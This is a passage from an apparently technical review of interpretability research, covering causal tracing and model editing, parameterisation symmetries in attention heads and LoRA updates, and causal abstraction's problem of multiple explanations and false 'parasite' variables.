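The blocks chosen by patching did worst on maths. They did slightly better than random blocks on the other tasks, but by less than the variation between training runs. Patching also showed no clear advantage in adapters with only one to three blocks, where the choice ought to matter most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to patching, because the blocks were chosen by their attention heads even though MLP blocks took most of the top places in the full ranking. The results still show that a successful patch isn't enough reason to expect a better adapter.

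#### Causal tracing and knowledge editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had found a similar separation when editing facts. They studied causal tracing, a form of patching within one model. A researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much the prediction recovers. Researchers had used such results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, the rank-one editing method.

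Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, as they should if tracing finds where a model stores a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

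ROME edits succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects failures at the last layer. But the researchers also tried other editing methods, for which the choice of layer explained less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on a task that closely resembled it, in which the model learned to give the right answer despite the noise.

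Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, which is a different question from where an edit can override that information. An override may work at many layers, whether or not they normally hold the fact.

#### Later tests

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. Following earlier work, they used trained probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, then added a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads. This made the model's answers more truthful on a test, while the same treatment of random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

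The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets then did about as well as the chosen heads, and both came close to the result of training the output matrices throughout the model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of them had scored well on the probes. An optimised edit can succeed at many sites, so success at one site is little evidence that the behaviour normally depends on it. Cross-model patching is less flexible because it inserts values from a run of the fine-tuned model.

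Research on model editing has also moved towards choosing where to edit by trial. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) compares many places to fine-tune and keeps the ones that work best. Its method outperformed leading editing methods and handled up to 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters. However, most of this literature concerns single facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of learning.

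*Navigating by Old Maps* tests a wider range of tasks and suggests a reason why localisation is a poor guide to training. The study found the circuit for a task in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then fine-tuned only the 800 weight matrices in that circuit. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices. When the goal was to make the model forget hazardous biology, training the circuit worked slightly better than training random matrices, with the model failing 73.6 per cent of the test questions rather than 71.6 per cent.

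When the researchers let the whole model train freely, the circuits moved, especially their attention components. A circuit found before training can therefore leave out matrices that the model will need afterwards. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, and then trained only that circuit's matrices in the original model. This did substantially better on arithmetic. The method requires the full fine-tuning run that localisation was meant to avoid, but the result suggests that location can matter for training when the circuit is found in the fine-tuned model.

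## Claims that survive a change of parameterisation

Claims about circuits, gradients and weight changes refer to particular matrices, but many different sets of matrices give a network exactly the same output on every input. If a claim is true of one set and false of another, it is partly a claim about how the network is parameterised.

### Rewriting a network without changing its outputs

A reparameterisation T changes the parameters θ but leaves the network's function f alone:

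f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every input x

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the symmetries of the common parts of a network, meaning the changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. The simplest is to renumber neurons. If neurons 3 and 8 of an MLP block are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the block adds up the same terms in a different order.

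ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, can be rescaled without changing the network's function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. Mixing two ReLU units usually changes the function, because the ReLU is applied to each unit separately.

Attention heads have more freedom. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so for any invertible matrix G the head can use

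W_Q → W_Q G and W_K → W_K (G⁻¹)ᵀ

and attend exactly as before. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. Many current models restrict the choice of G for queries and keys because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. As Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, explains, only rotations and rescalings within each pair then preserve the scores at every distance. A single coordinate of a query is therefore a much less definite thing than a single ReLU neuron.

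### A head with one query weight and one key weight

If an attention head's query and key matrices are the single numbers 2 and 3, its attention score for inputs x and y is 2x × 3y = 6xy. The weights 20 and 0.3 give the same score. The gradients below are the derivatives of the product with respect to each weight.

| Quantity | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 20 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 6xy | 6xy |
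| Change in the query weight that raises the product to 6.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gradient for the query weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for the key weight | 2 | 20 |
| Query weight times its gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Product after one gradient step with learning rate 0.01 | 6.13 | 10.00 |

One version needs a weight change ten times as large to produce the same change in behaviour, which is another reason to distrust the size of an update as a measure of its importance. The last row shows that two base models with identical outputs can produce different outputs after the same training step, because the gradient step depends on the individual weights, not only on their product.

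Reverting a single matrix can also give a wrong result if the base and fine-tuned models use different parameterisations. Suppose fine-tuning changes a query weight and a key weight from 2 and 3 to 2.2 and 3, and someone then rewrites the fine-tuned weights as 22 and 0.3, which leaves their product at 6.6. Reverting only the query weight gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches neither model's product. Reverting both weights gives 6, the base model's product. The two models normally share a parameterisation because fine-tuning starts from the base weights. But some compression methods rescale weights, and comparing single matrices is unsafe after that. In their CLIP experiments, Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by reverting query and key matrices together, and value and output matrices together.

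### Deleting a component of a LoRA update

The factors of a LoRA update, ΔW = BA, have the same freedom as a head's matrices, because BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A for any invertible G. An update of rank r is a sum of r components, each a column of B multiplied by the matching row of A. The choice of G can change these components without changing ΔW, so deleting them one at a time to see what each does can give different results for the same update.

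Consider the update diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate of an input and keeps the second. Here are two ways to factor it, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

| | Plain factors | Mixed factors |
|---|---|---|
| B | [2 0; 0 1] | [2 2; 0 1] |
| A | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 −1; 0 1] |
| Component 1 | [2 0; 0 0] | [2 −2; 0 0] |
| Update without component 1 | [0 0; 0 1] | [0 2; 0 1] |
| Its output for the input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

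The full update maps (0, 1) to (0, 1). Deleting component 1 leaves this output unchanged with the plain factors, but adds 2 to its first coordinate with the mixed ones. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that the ambiguity has no upper limit. The choice of G can give component 1 any size at or above the update's smallest non-zero singular value, which is 1 here. Rescaling and relabelling the components are the only changes that leave the set of possible deletions unchanged.

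The singular value decomposition offers a way to choose. It writes the update as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the output directions u are perpendicular to one another, as are the input directions v, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. This depends only on ΔW, so every factorisation leads to the same answer. If the non-zero singular values all differ, the components are unique, since reversing the signs of u and v together changes nothing. For diag(2, 1) they are the plain components in the table. For diag(2, 2), however, the values tie and any two perpendicular directions will do. When two values nearly tie, a tiny change in the weights can turn the directions a long way.

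Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) show in *W2T* that removing the ambiguity has practical value. They converted LoRA updates to singular components and trained a transformer to predict each adapted model's accuracy on school science questions from the weights alone. The average error was 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.77 to 1.29 for three methods that read the raw factors and 0.43 for a fourth method whose architecture respects the symmetry. Like a successful probe, this result is evidence only of association. It does not show that each singular direction has its own function, and a network may well use two of them for one purpose.

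Training can also favour one set of components. *BayesLoRA*, the method in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), uses a training objective that distinguishes between factorisations with the same product, and learns how relevant each component is. On two text-classification tasks, adding components in order of learned relevance rebuilt the update much faster than adding them in random order, and nearly as fast as the singular value decomposition. This close match shows that the order reflects how much each component contributes to the size of the update, which may differ from its importance for behaviour.

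### The audit of gradient rankings

Engineers who want a smaller model often rank its attention heads by the size of the loss gradient for their weights and remove the lowest-ranked heads. Kim tested whether such rankings change when the weights are rewritten. Kim first checked that the rewritten model gave the same outputs, then recomputed the ranking and compared which heads would be removed.

If someone multiplies a head's query weights by c and divides its key weights by c, the size S of its gradient becomes

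S(c)² = g_Q²/c² + g_K²c²

where g_Q and g_K are the original sizes of the query and key gradients. In the one-dimensional head they are 3 and 2, so S is about 3.6 for the original weights and 20 for the rewritten ones. The smallest possible value is √12, about 3.5, and there is no largest value. Each head has its own c, so one can raise the heads' scores one after another until they stand in any chosen order. This is the idea behind Kim's theorem: provided that no head has a zero gradient on either side, every possible ranking is attainable without any change to the function. Kim carried out the construction on a layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads. No prediction changed.

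The main experiment covered 66 cases from models fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In each case, Kim rescaled the heads of one layer by factors between 0.125 and 10 and compared the three highest-ranked heads before and after. The median overlap was one head. Two random selections of three heads from 12 would share 0.75 heads on average, so the overlap was close to chance.

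#### Four heads in ELECTRA

The largest effect on accuracy was in ELECTRA, a text classifier that Kim tested on judging film reviews. It has 144 heads and an accuracy of 95.18 per cent. Kim ranked all the heads by gradient and removed the lowest 22, once with the original weights and once after a strong rescaling of the queries and keys. The two selections shared 18 heads. Removing the heads selected with the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92 per cent, about what guessing would give, while removing those selected after rescaling left it at 94.84 per cent.

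The selection based on the trained weights removed every head in the final layer and damaged the model, while the selection based on the rescaled weights kept two of those heads. The trained parameterisation is therefore not automatically the right one for choosing which heads to remove, but a single rescaling that happened to work better is no reason to prefer rescaled weights either.

These were stress tests. In eight public models that Kim examined, the norms of paired query and key weights differed by a factor of at most 1.19, and those of value and output weights by at most 1.43. Three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning barely changed this imbalance in DistilBERT. Rescaling DistilBERT by milder factors, between 0.5 and 2, left an average overlap of 79 per cent in its top three heads. Rescaling value and output weights within this range changed a pruned model's accuracy by 17.9 percentage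 points on a paraphrase task, but by less than one point on film reviews. The audit therefore doesn't imply that most published head rankings are badly wrong, but it does show that a raw gradient ranking can't be read as a fact about the function the model computes.

Kim found the same instability in six LoRA adapters, where rescaling changed which components had the lowest scores. On film reviews, the two sets of components selected for deletion had a median overlap of about 40 per cent of their combined members, but accuracy after deletion differed by a median of only 0.34 points. Two selections can therefore be equally harmless to delete even when they imply different conclusions about which components matter.

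#### Remedies and their limits

| Remedy | Changes it withstands | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the whole head and measure how far the outputs move | Rescaling and mixing inside the head | Needs a separate run for every head |
| Multiply the size of the weights by the size of their gradient | Rescaling | Can change when coordinates mix |
| Rescale each pair of matrices to equal norms before measuring | Rescaling | Makes rankings agree, but they may still be poor |
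| Measure the gradient for the whole LoRA product | Any change of factors | Gives no score to individual components |

The first three remedies selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 cases. In the one-dimensional head, equalising the norms sets both weights to √6, whichever version one starts from. The last remedy measures how steeply the loss responds to changes in BA that keep its rank. It can't rank components because the product does not determine what they are, as the diag(2, 1) example showed.

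### Measurements that need no remedy

A change of parameterisation leaves the input-output function the same by definition, and so also the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Inside an attention head, the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O stay fixed, so on any given prompt the head adds the same vector to the residual stream as before. Zeroing that vector, replacing it with its mean or patching in its value from another prompt therefore has the same effect before and after the change. For LoRA, the whole update ΔW is invariant.

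Some measures computed from the weights also survive a change of parameterisation. One is the first-order estimate that Sun and colleagues used to screen neurons. It multiplies the weight change by the gradient, and the product stays the same as long as the base and fine-tuned models have the same scaling. In the one-dimensional head, it is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in one version and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in the other.

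Bento built a measure of this kind to study attention heads without running the model. It compares how much rotary position encoding changes a head's query-key product with the size of the unrotated product:

ρ = average over distances Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖²

P(Δ) is the change that the encoding causes when two tokens are Δ positions apart. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head, which helps continue a repeated pattern by finding what followed the current token earlier. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so heads whose scores could depend only slightly on position tended to behave more strongly as induction heads. Bento interprets ρ as a measure of what a head can do, since a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given prompt. The correlation also doesn't show that a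 low ρ causes a head to do induction.

A measure is invariant only with respect to a stated set of changes. Adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores does not change its attention pattern, because the softmax that turns scores into proportions cancels the addition. Bento points out that ρ can still change when the weights produce such a shift. A measure can therefore be invariant under every change of G and still differ between heads that attend identically.

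In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) used invariance to decide what to measure before running any experiments. The study relies on a matrix that approximates how a change at one layer affects the final residual stream. A network with the same outputs can have a residual stream ten times as large at that layer, which makes the matrix a tenth as large. Mazaheri therefore excluded any measure that depends on the scale of the matrix and read all results after the model's final normalisation, which removes the scale.

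### Equal functions and different mechanisms

A claim that survives these rewritings does not depend on one network's coordinates. When people call a mechanism independent of its weights, they often mean the stronger claim that differently built networks carry out the same algorithm. An example is the claim that a model identifies the pope by looking up the latest holder of an office. Invariance under rescaling is not evidence for this stronger kind of claim, because a rescaled network is the same network with the same parts.

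Two small ReLU networks illustrate the difference. Each has two hidden neurons and takes two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

difference network: max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

counting network: max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

The difference network checks whether either bit exceeds the other. The counting network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. They agree on all four inputs, but removing the second neuron has different effects:

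| Bits a, b | Both intact networks | Difference network after removal | Counting network after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Renumbering or rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other, and their algorithms also differ. In the counting network, the first neuron holds the number of ones. In the difference network, both neurons are zero for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, so its hidden layer cannot distinguish no ones from two. An experiment that sets the count to a new value is therefore possible only in the counting network. Training doesn't necessarily settle on one solution. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) reports that two-neuron ReLU networks trained on this task from random starting weights reached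 six solutions, in two families with nearly unrelated internal representations.

Two networks can respond differently to ablation and still use the same algorithm. Suppose two identical neurons compute max(0, x), and the network outputs a weighted sum of the two. With outgoing weights of 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 2 and −1, the output is max(0, x) for every x. But when x = 4, removing the first neuron leaves an output of 0, 2 or −4, respectively. Someone could split an attention head in the same way, into two copies that each write half of its output. Rewriting the inside of a head therefore doesn't change the effect of ablating the whole head, but dividing its output among several heads can. To show that two networks share an algorithm, researchers have to match their intermediate values and intervene on them, which is what causal abstraction is for.

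### What identical outputs do determine

Equal outputs generally constrain hidden layers very little, but they do constrain the last one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two language models whose final hidden states have the same number of dimensions. If the models give identical logits on every input, an invertible linear map, plus a constant if the output layer has biases, turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. The result assumes that the hidden states span all their dimensions and that the rank of the output matrix equals the number of hidden dimensions. Language models can meet the rank condition because they have far more tokens than hidden dimensions, but the two-bit networks can't because they have one output and two hidden neurons.

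A linear probe for the final layer of one model therefore has an exact counterpart in the other. A claim that a property sits in one coordinate may not carry over, because the linear map can spread that coordinate over all the others. Lee and Kondor confirmed that probes using only a few products of coordinates fail in this way after a change of coordinates, while probes that could use all such products scored the same as before.

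Earlier layers are much freer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how free they are in networks with two layers and no non-linear step, which compute W₂W₁x. The hidden activations are W₁x, and any invertible Q gives another solution with weights W₂Q⁻¹ and QW₁. If both matrices are the identity, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden vectors, whose inner product is 0. With

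W₁ = [1 1; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 −1; 0 1]

the outputs are the same, but the hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their inner product is 1.

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers collect these inner products for all pairs of inputs into a similarity matrix, then compare matrices between networks, or between networks and brains. They often take a close match as a sign of similar processing. Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same function can have almost any similarity matrix. In one example, they arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also show that networks with different functions can have the same matrix, because changing only W₂ alters the function but leaves the hidden activations unchanged.

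Theiss and colleagues show that extra neurons give non-linear networks more ways to change the similarity matrix without changing the function, because the neurons' effects on the output can cancel. As a network with one ReLU layer gets wider, the range of possible correlations between its similarity matrix and any reference matrix grows until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the test inputs are few and varied enough, these limits are almost −1 and almost 1. A high similarity score between two wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they use the same algorithm, unless something about their training restricts which matrices they can have.

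### When training or noise favours one solution

Requiring the weights to be small can provide such a restriction. In the linear example, the squared entries of both matrices sum to 4 for the identity pair and to 6 for the other pair. Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the lowest possible sum have the same similarity matrix. Their hidden vectors may still differ by a rotation, so the function determines how similar the hidden vectors for two inputs are, but not what any single neuron represents.

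Noise in the weights has a related effect. If each weight varies randomly by a small amount, the expected loss, with suitably scaled noise, is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X contains the P training inputs and c doesn't depend on the choice of solution. Large hidden activations amplify errors in W₂, and large output weights amplify errors in W₁, so robust networks keep both small. These solutions also have a unique similarity matrix. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the loss then depends only on the product W₂W₁. Low error on new data doesn't favour one version over another for the same reason.

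The researchers found a similar pattern in ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits. Rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with no influence on the output didn't change the networks' answers, but all three versions got worse faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplication did the least harm, since the noise in the copies partly averaged out. For non-linear networks, Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which the smallest weights again lead to a unique similarity matrix, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

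Gradient descent often finds solutions with small weights, and many training recipes penalise large ones. Braun and colleagues regard this bias towards small weights as a tendency of particular training methods, so anyone who relies on it needs to check that it holds for the networks they are studying.

A preference for small weights can determine which neuron learns which feature. In an ordinary network, a feature that ends up in neuron 7 in one training run may end up in neuron 12 in the next. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study networks in which the designer makes neurons unequal, for example by fixing some of their weights. This alone may not determine where each feature ends up. If a neuron has no access to a certain pixel, its brightness can often be inferred from neighbouring pixels, so on real data the neuron can still learn the same features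 as one with full access, though it may need much larger weights. If all other assignments of features to neurons require considerably larger weights, training tends to produce the same assignment each time, and a claim about neuron 7 can then hold for more than one run.

### Claims about one checkpoint

A claim about particular weights can be true and useful even if it fails for an equivalent network, just as a page reference can be correct for only one edition of a book and still help everyone who owns that edition. Deleting component 1 from a stored LoRA file has a definite result that anyone with the file can reproduce. An engineer who wants to shrink or repair that model needs this kind of information, even if the result would differ for another factorisation of the same update.

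Such claims often extend to related models. Because a base model and its fine-tuned versions normally share a parameterisation, Nief and colleagues could exchange single matrices between them. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted all four of an attention head's matrices together, so rescaling the head internally would not have changed their result. The transplant still relied on both checkpoints using the same directions in the residual stream for the same information. A model trained from different random initial weights would generally use other directions, so the same head would probably be useless in it.

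A claim's scope depends on its wording. "Reverting the query matrix removes the behaviour" applies to one pair of checkpoints with matching scales, while "Reverting the query-key product removes the behaviour" also covers every rewriting of the weights inside the head. Kim's procedure is an easy way to test the difference: it rewrites the weights, confirms that the outputs are the same, and repeats the measurement.

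## When several explanations pass the same causal tests

Kim's check can show that a result still holds after the weights are rewritten. To support a claim about an algorithm, researchers must also establish which steps the network takes. Causal abstraction is the main formal way to do this. It treats the network and a proposed algorithm as two causal models of the same process, one detailed and one simple, and compares the effects of intervening on each.

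### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a task about two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (P), then whether the second pair matches (Q), and answers "yes" if P and Q agree.

They wrote out by hand the weights of a network that follows this algorithm. In a cut-down version, the inputs are four bits, a, b, c and d, and the hidden layer has four ReLU neurons:

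max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c)

Let p be the sum of the first two neurons and q the sum of the last two, so that p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), and the network answers "yes" if the result is zero or less.

To test whether the network follows the algorithm, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Here, P is true when the first two neurons are equal, and Q is true when the last two are equal.
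2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
3. Copy the neurons that belong to one variable from the source run into the base run, let the network finish, and record its answer.
4. Copy the same variable from source to base in the algorithm, and work out its answer.
5. Compare the two answers.

Copying a value from the source run into the base run is called an interchange intervention. In the network, it is activation patching. The algorithm adds a prediction of what the patch should do:

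| | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 0, 1, 0 | p = 1, q = 1, result −1.98: yes | P false, Q false: yes |
| Source input 0, 0, 1, 1 | p = 0, q = 0, result 0: yes | P true, Q true: yes |
| Base input with Q from the source | p = 1, q = 0, result 0.01: no | P false, Q true: no |

The patch combines parts of two "yes" runs and gives "no", as the algorithm predicts. For a perfect match, this has to work for every permitted intervention i:

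τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and ω maps each intervention on the network to its counterpart in the algorithm. Intervening and then mapping must give the same result as mapping and then intervening. The original example uses three shapes instead of bits, which gives 81 inputs and 531,441 combinations of one base input and two source inputs. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

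Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If the base and source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy. The score needs a baseline because a patch that does nothing can still score well. If copying the variable changes the algorithm's answer in only 30 per cent of the tested pairs, such a patch will score 70 per cent in a network that solves the task.

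Trained networks also tend to spread a variable over many neurons. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an earlier study of a network trained on the pairs task. The study found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm, but it did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Distributed alignment search learns such rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementing an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps.

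The map allows the same claim to hold for networks with different weights. If someone rewrites a network so that every hidden vector h becomes Gh, the map can undo G first, and every interchange intervention then gives the same result as before. The same algorithm can also match two networks that have no weights in common. But the permitted maps must be able to undo the rewriting. A rotation can't undo the rescaling of a single neuron, so a match that uses only rotations may disappear after a harmless change of scale. Permitting every invertible linear map solves this problem but makes false matches easier to find.

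### Counting the explanations of a small network

A network can perfectly match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value followed from the gates before it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total, even though the researchers ignored differences that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

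Méloux and colleagues also started with algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. XOR can mean "a or b, but not both", or "a without b, or b without a", and each wording suggests different intermediate steps. Within the depth they allowed, they found 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT. They tested two of these on the network, and both had perfect minimal mappings, 159 in total. Each mapping had an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, and none was nested inside another.

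Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, so a spare neuron can multiply these totals, and tens of thousands of explanations don't imply tens of thousands of different algorithms. The search may also have missed explanations, because it left out 54 algorithms and, in the circuit approach, any gate spread over several neurons. The most important result is that two different algorithms both passed perfectly. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so the behaviour puts few constraints on what happens inside the network.

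Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

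Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates the network had to compute rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. A network that needs its neurons for several tasks presumably leaves less room for alternative explanations. Language models perform a huge number of tasks with the same weights, which should reduce the ambiguity, but they are also far larger, which should increase it. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

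The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. The problem therefore persists with realistic inputs, at least in a small part of a network.

### Different circuits in Pythia

Researchers cannot search a language model exhaustively, but they can search it repeatedly and test whether the circuits they find do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 searches in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after A B C D … A B C. Each model had three searches in each of five conditions. Four conditions used tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common in Pythia's training data, and the fifth was a mixed control.

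The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences do not establish that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, because connections found with one band also helped on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, internal states from prompts in one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also found different circuits, which means the search produced much of the variation.

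The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation had already shown that the two tasks used different components, the tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. In Pythia, the tests could miss accuracy differences smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and they did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component.

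The scoring method can hide these relationships. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only those the search selected, can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This makes circuits look more faithful than they are and obscures which connections matter.

Méloux and colleagues would count the 75 circuits as rival explanations, but in practice many are interchangeable versions of a common core. Keeping only the connections that recur in most searches is a sensible way to find that core, though it doesn't show which algorithm the core implements.

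### Maps without limits

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows how a flexible map can find a step that a system never takes. The circuit solves the pairs task with just two intermediate values. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later depends on it. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. One can still define the algorithm's variables as

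P = D₁ and Q = (D₁ equals D₂)

Since the right answer is "yes" exactly when P and Q agree, this makes Q true exactly when the second pair matches. Changing P while keeping Q fixed means flipping both D₁ and D₂, which flips the answer, as the algorithm requires. Every interchange intervention succeeds, although D₁ has no effect on the answer.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map can be any invertible function. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. The hidden state identifies the input that produced it, the algorithm determines the answer that should follow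 the intervention, and the map supplies a hidden state that produces this answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. The researchers trained flexible neural networks as maps for the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names in a sentence followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. In Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent. On the pairs task, it exceeded 80 per cent in an untrained network. Interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless the same kind of map fails on a random network.

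These results depend partly on how similar the test is to the training data. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A test with new names is therefore more informative than one that only rearranges the names used in training.

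Allowing only linear maps also helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. The researchers find this suggestive but have no formal argument that linear maps are the right choice. Linear maps can miss genuine variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence.

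Their own answer to the charge of triviality is that researchers should choose the class of maps according to what they want an explanation to do, and above all by how well the explanation predicts and generalises. This keeps causal abstraction from being empty once the class is chosen, but it gives no general rule for choosing the class.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can produce false matches too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a made-up English agreement rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model doesn't follow this rule, so it shouldn't contain a variable for the rule.

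Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and is −1 for both sentences because both subjects are singular. Now use a linear map to describe the state by two new coordinates:

z = g and w = n − g

For "man", z is −1 and w is 0. Copying z from the "woman" sentence changes it to 1 and leaves w at 0. Converting back gives n = w + z = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The map has connected two unrelated directions, so gender now seems to control the verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature.

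They found one for this rule in Pythia-1b. Rotations had some effect, but a slightly more flexible map that adds a linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates worked much better. The gender rule is easy to reject because the unpatched model doesn't follow it, but a parasite feature is more dangerous when the proposed variable is plausible.

Carrying the one in addition is such a case. To add 27 and 64, a person carries 1 from the units to the tens and gets 91. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations did not find this variable, but the more flexible maps did. The evidence suggests the model doesn't use what they found. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two relevant dimensions at layer 20, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing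 two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average.

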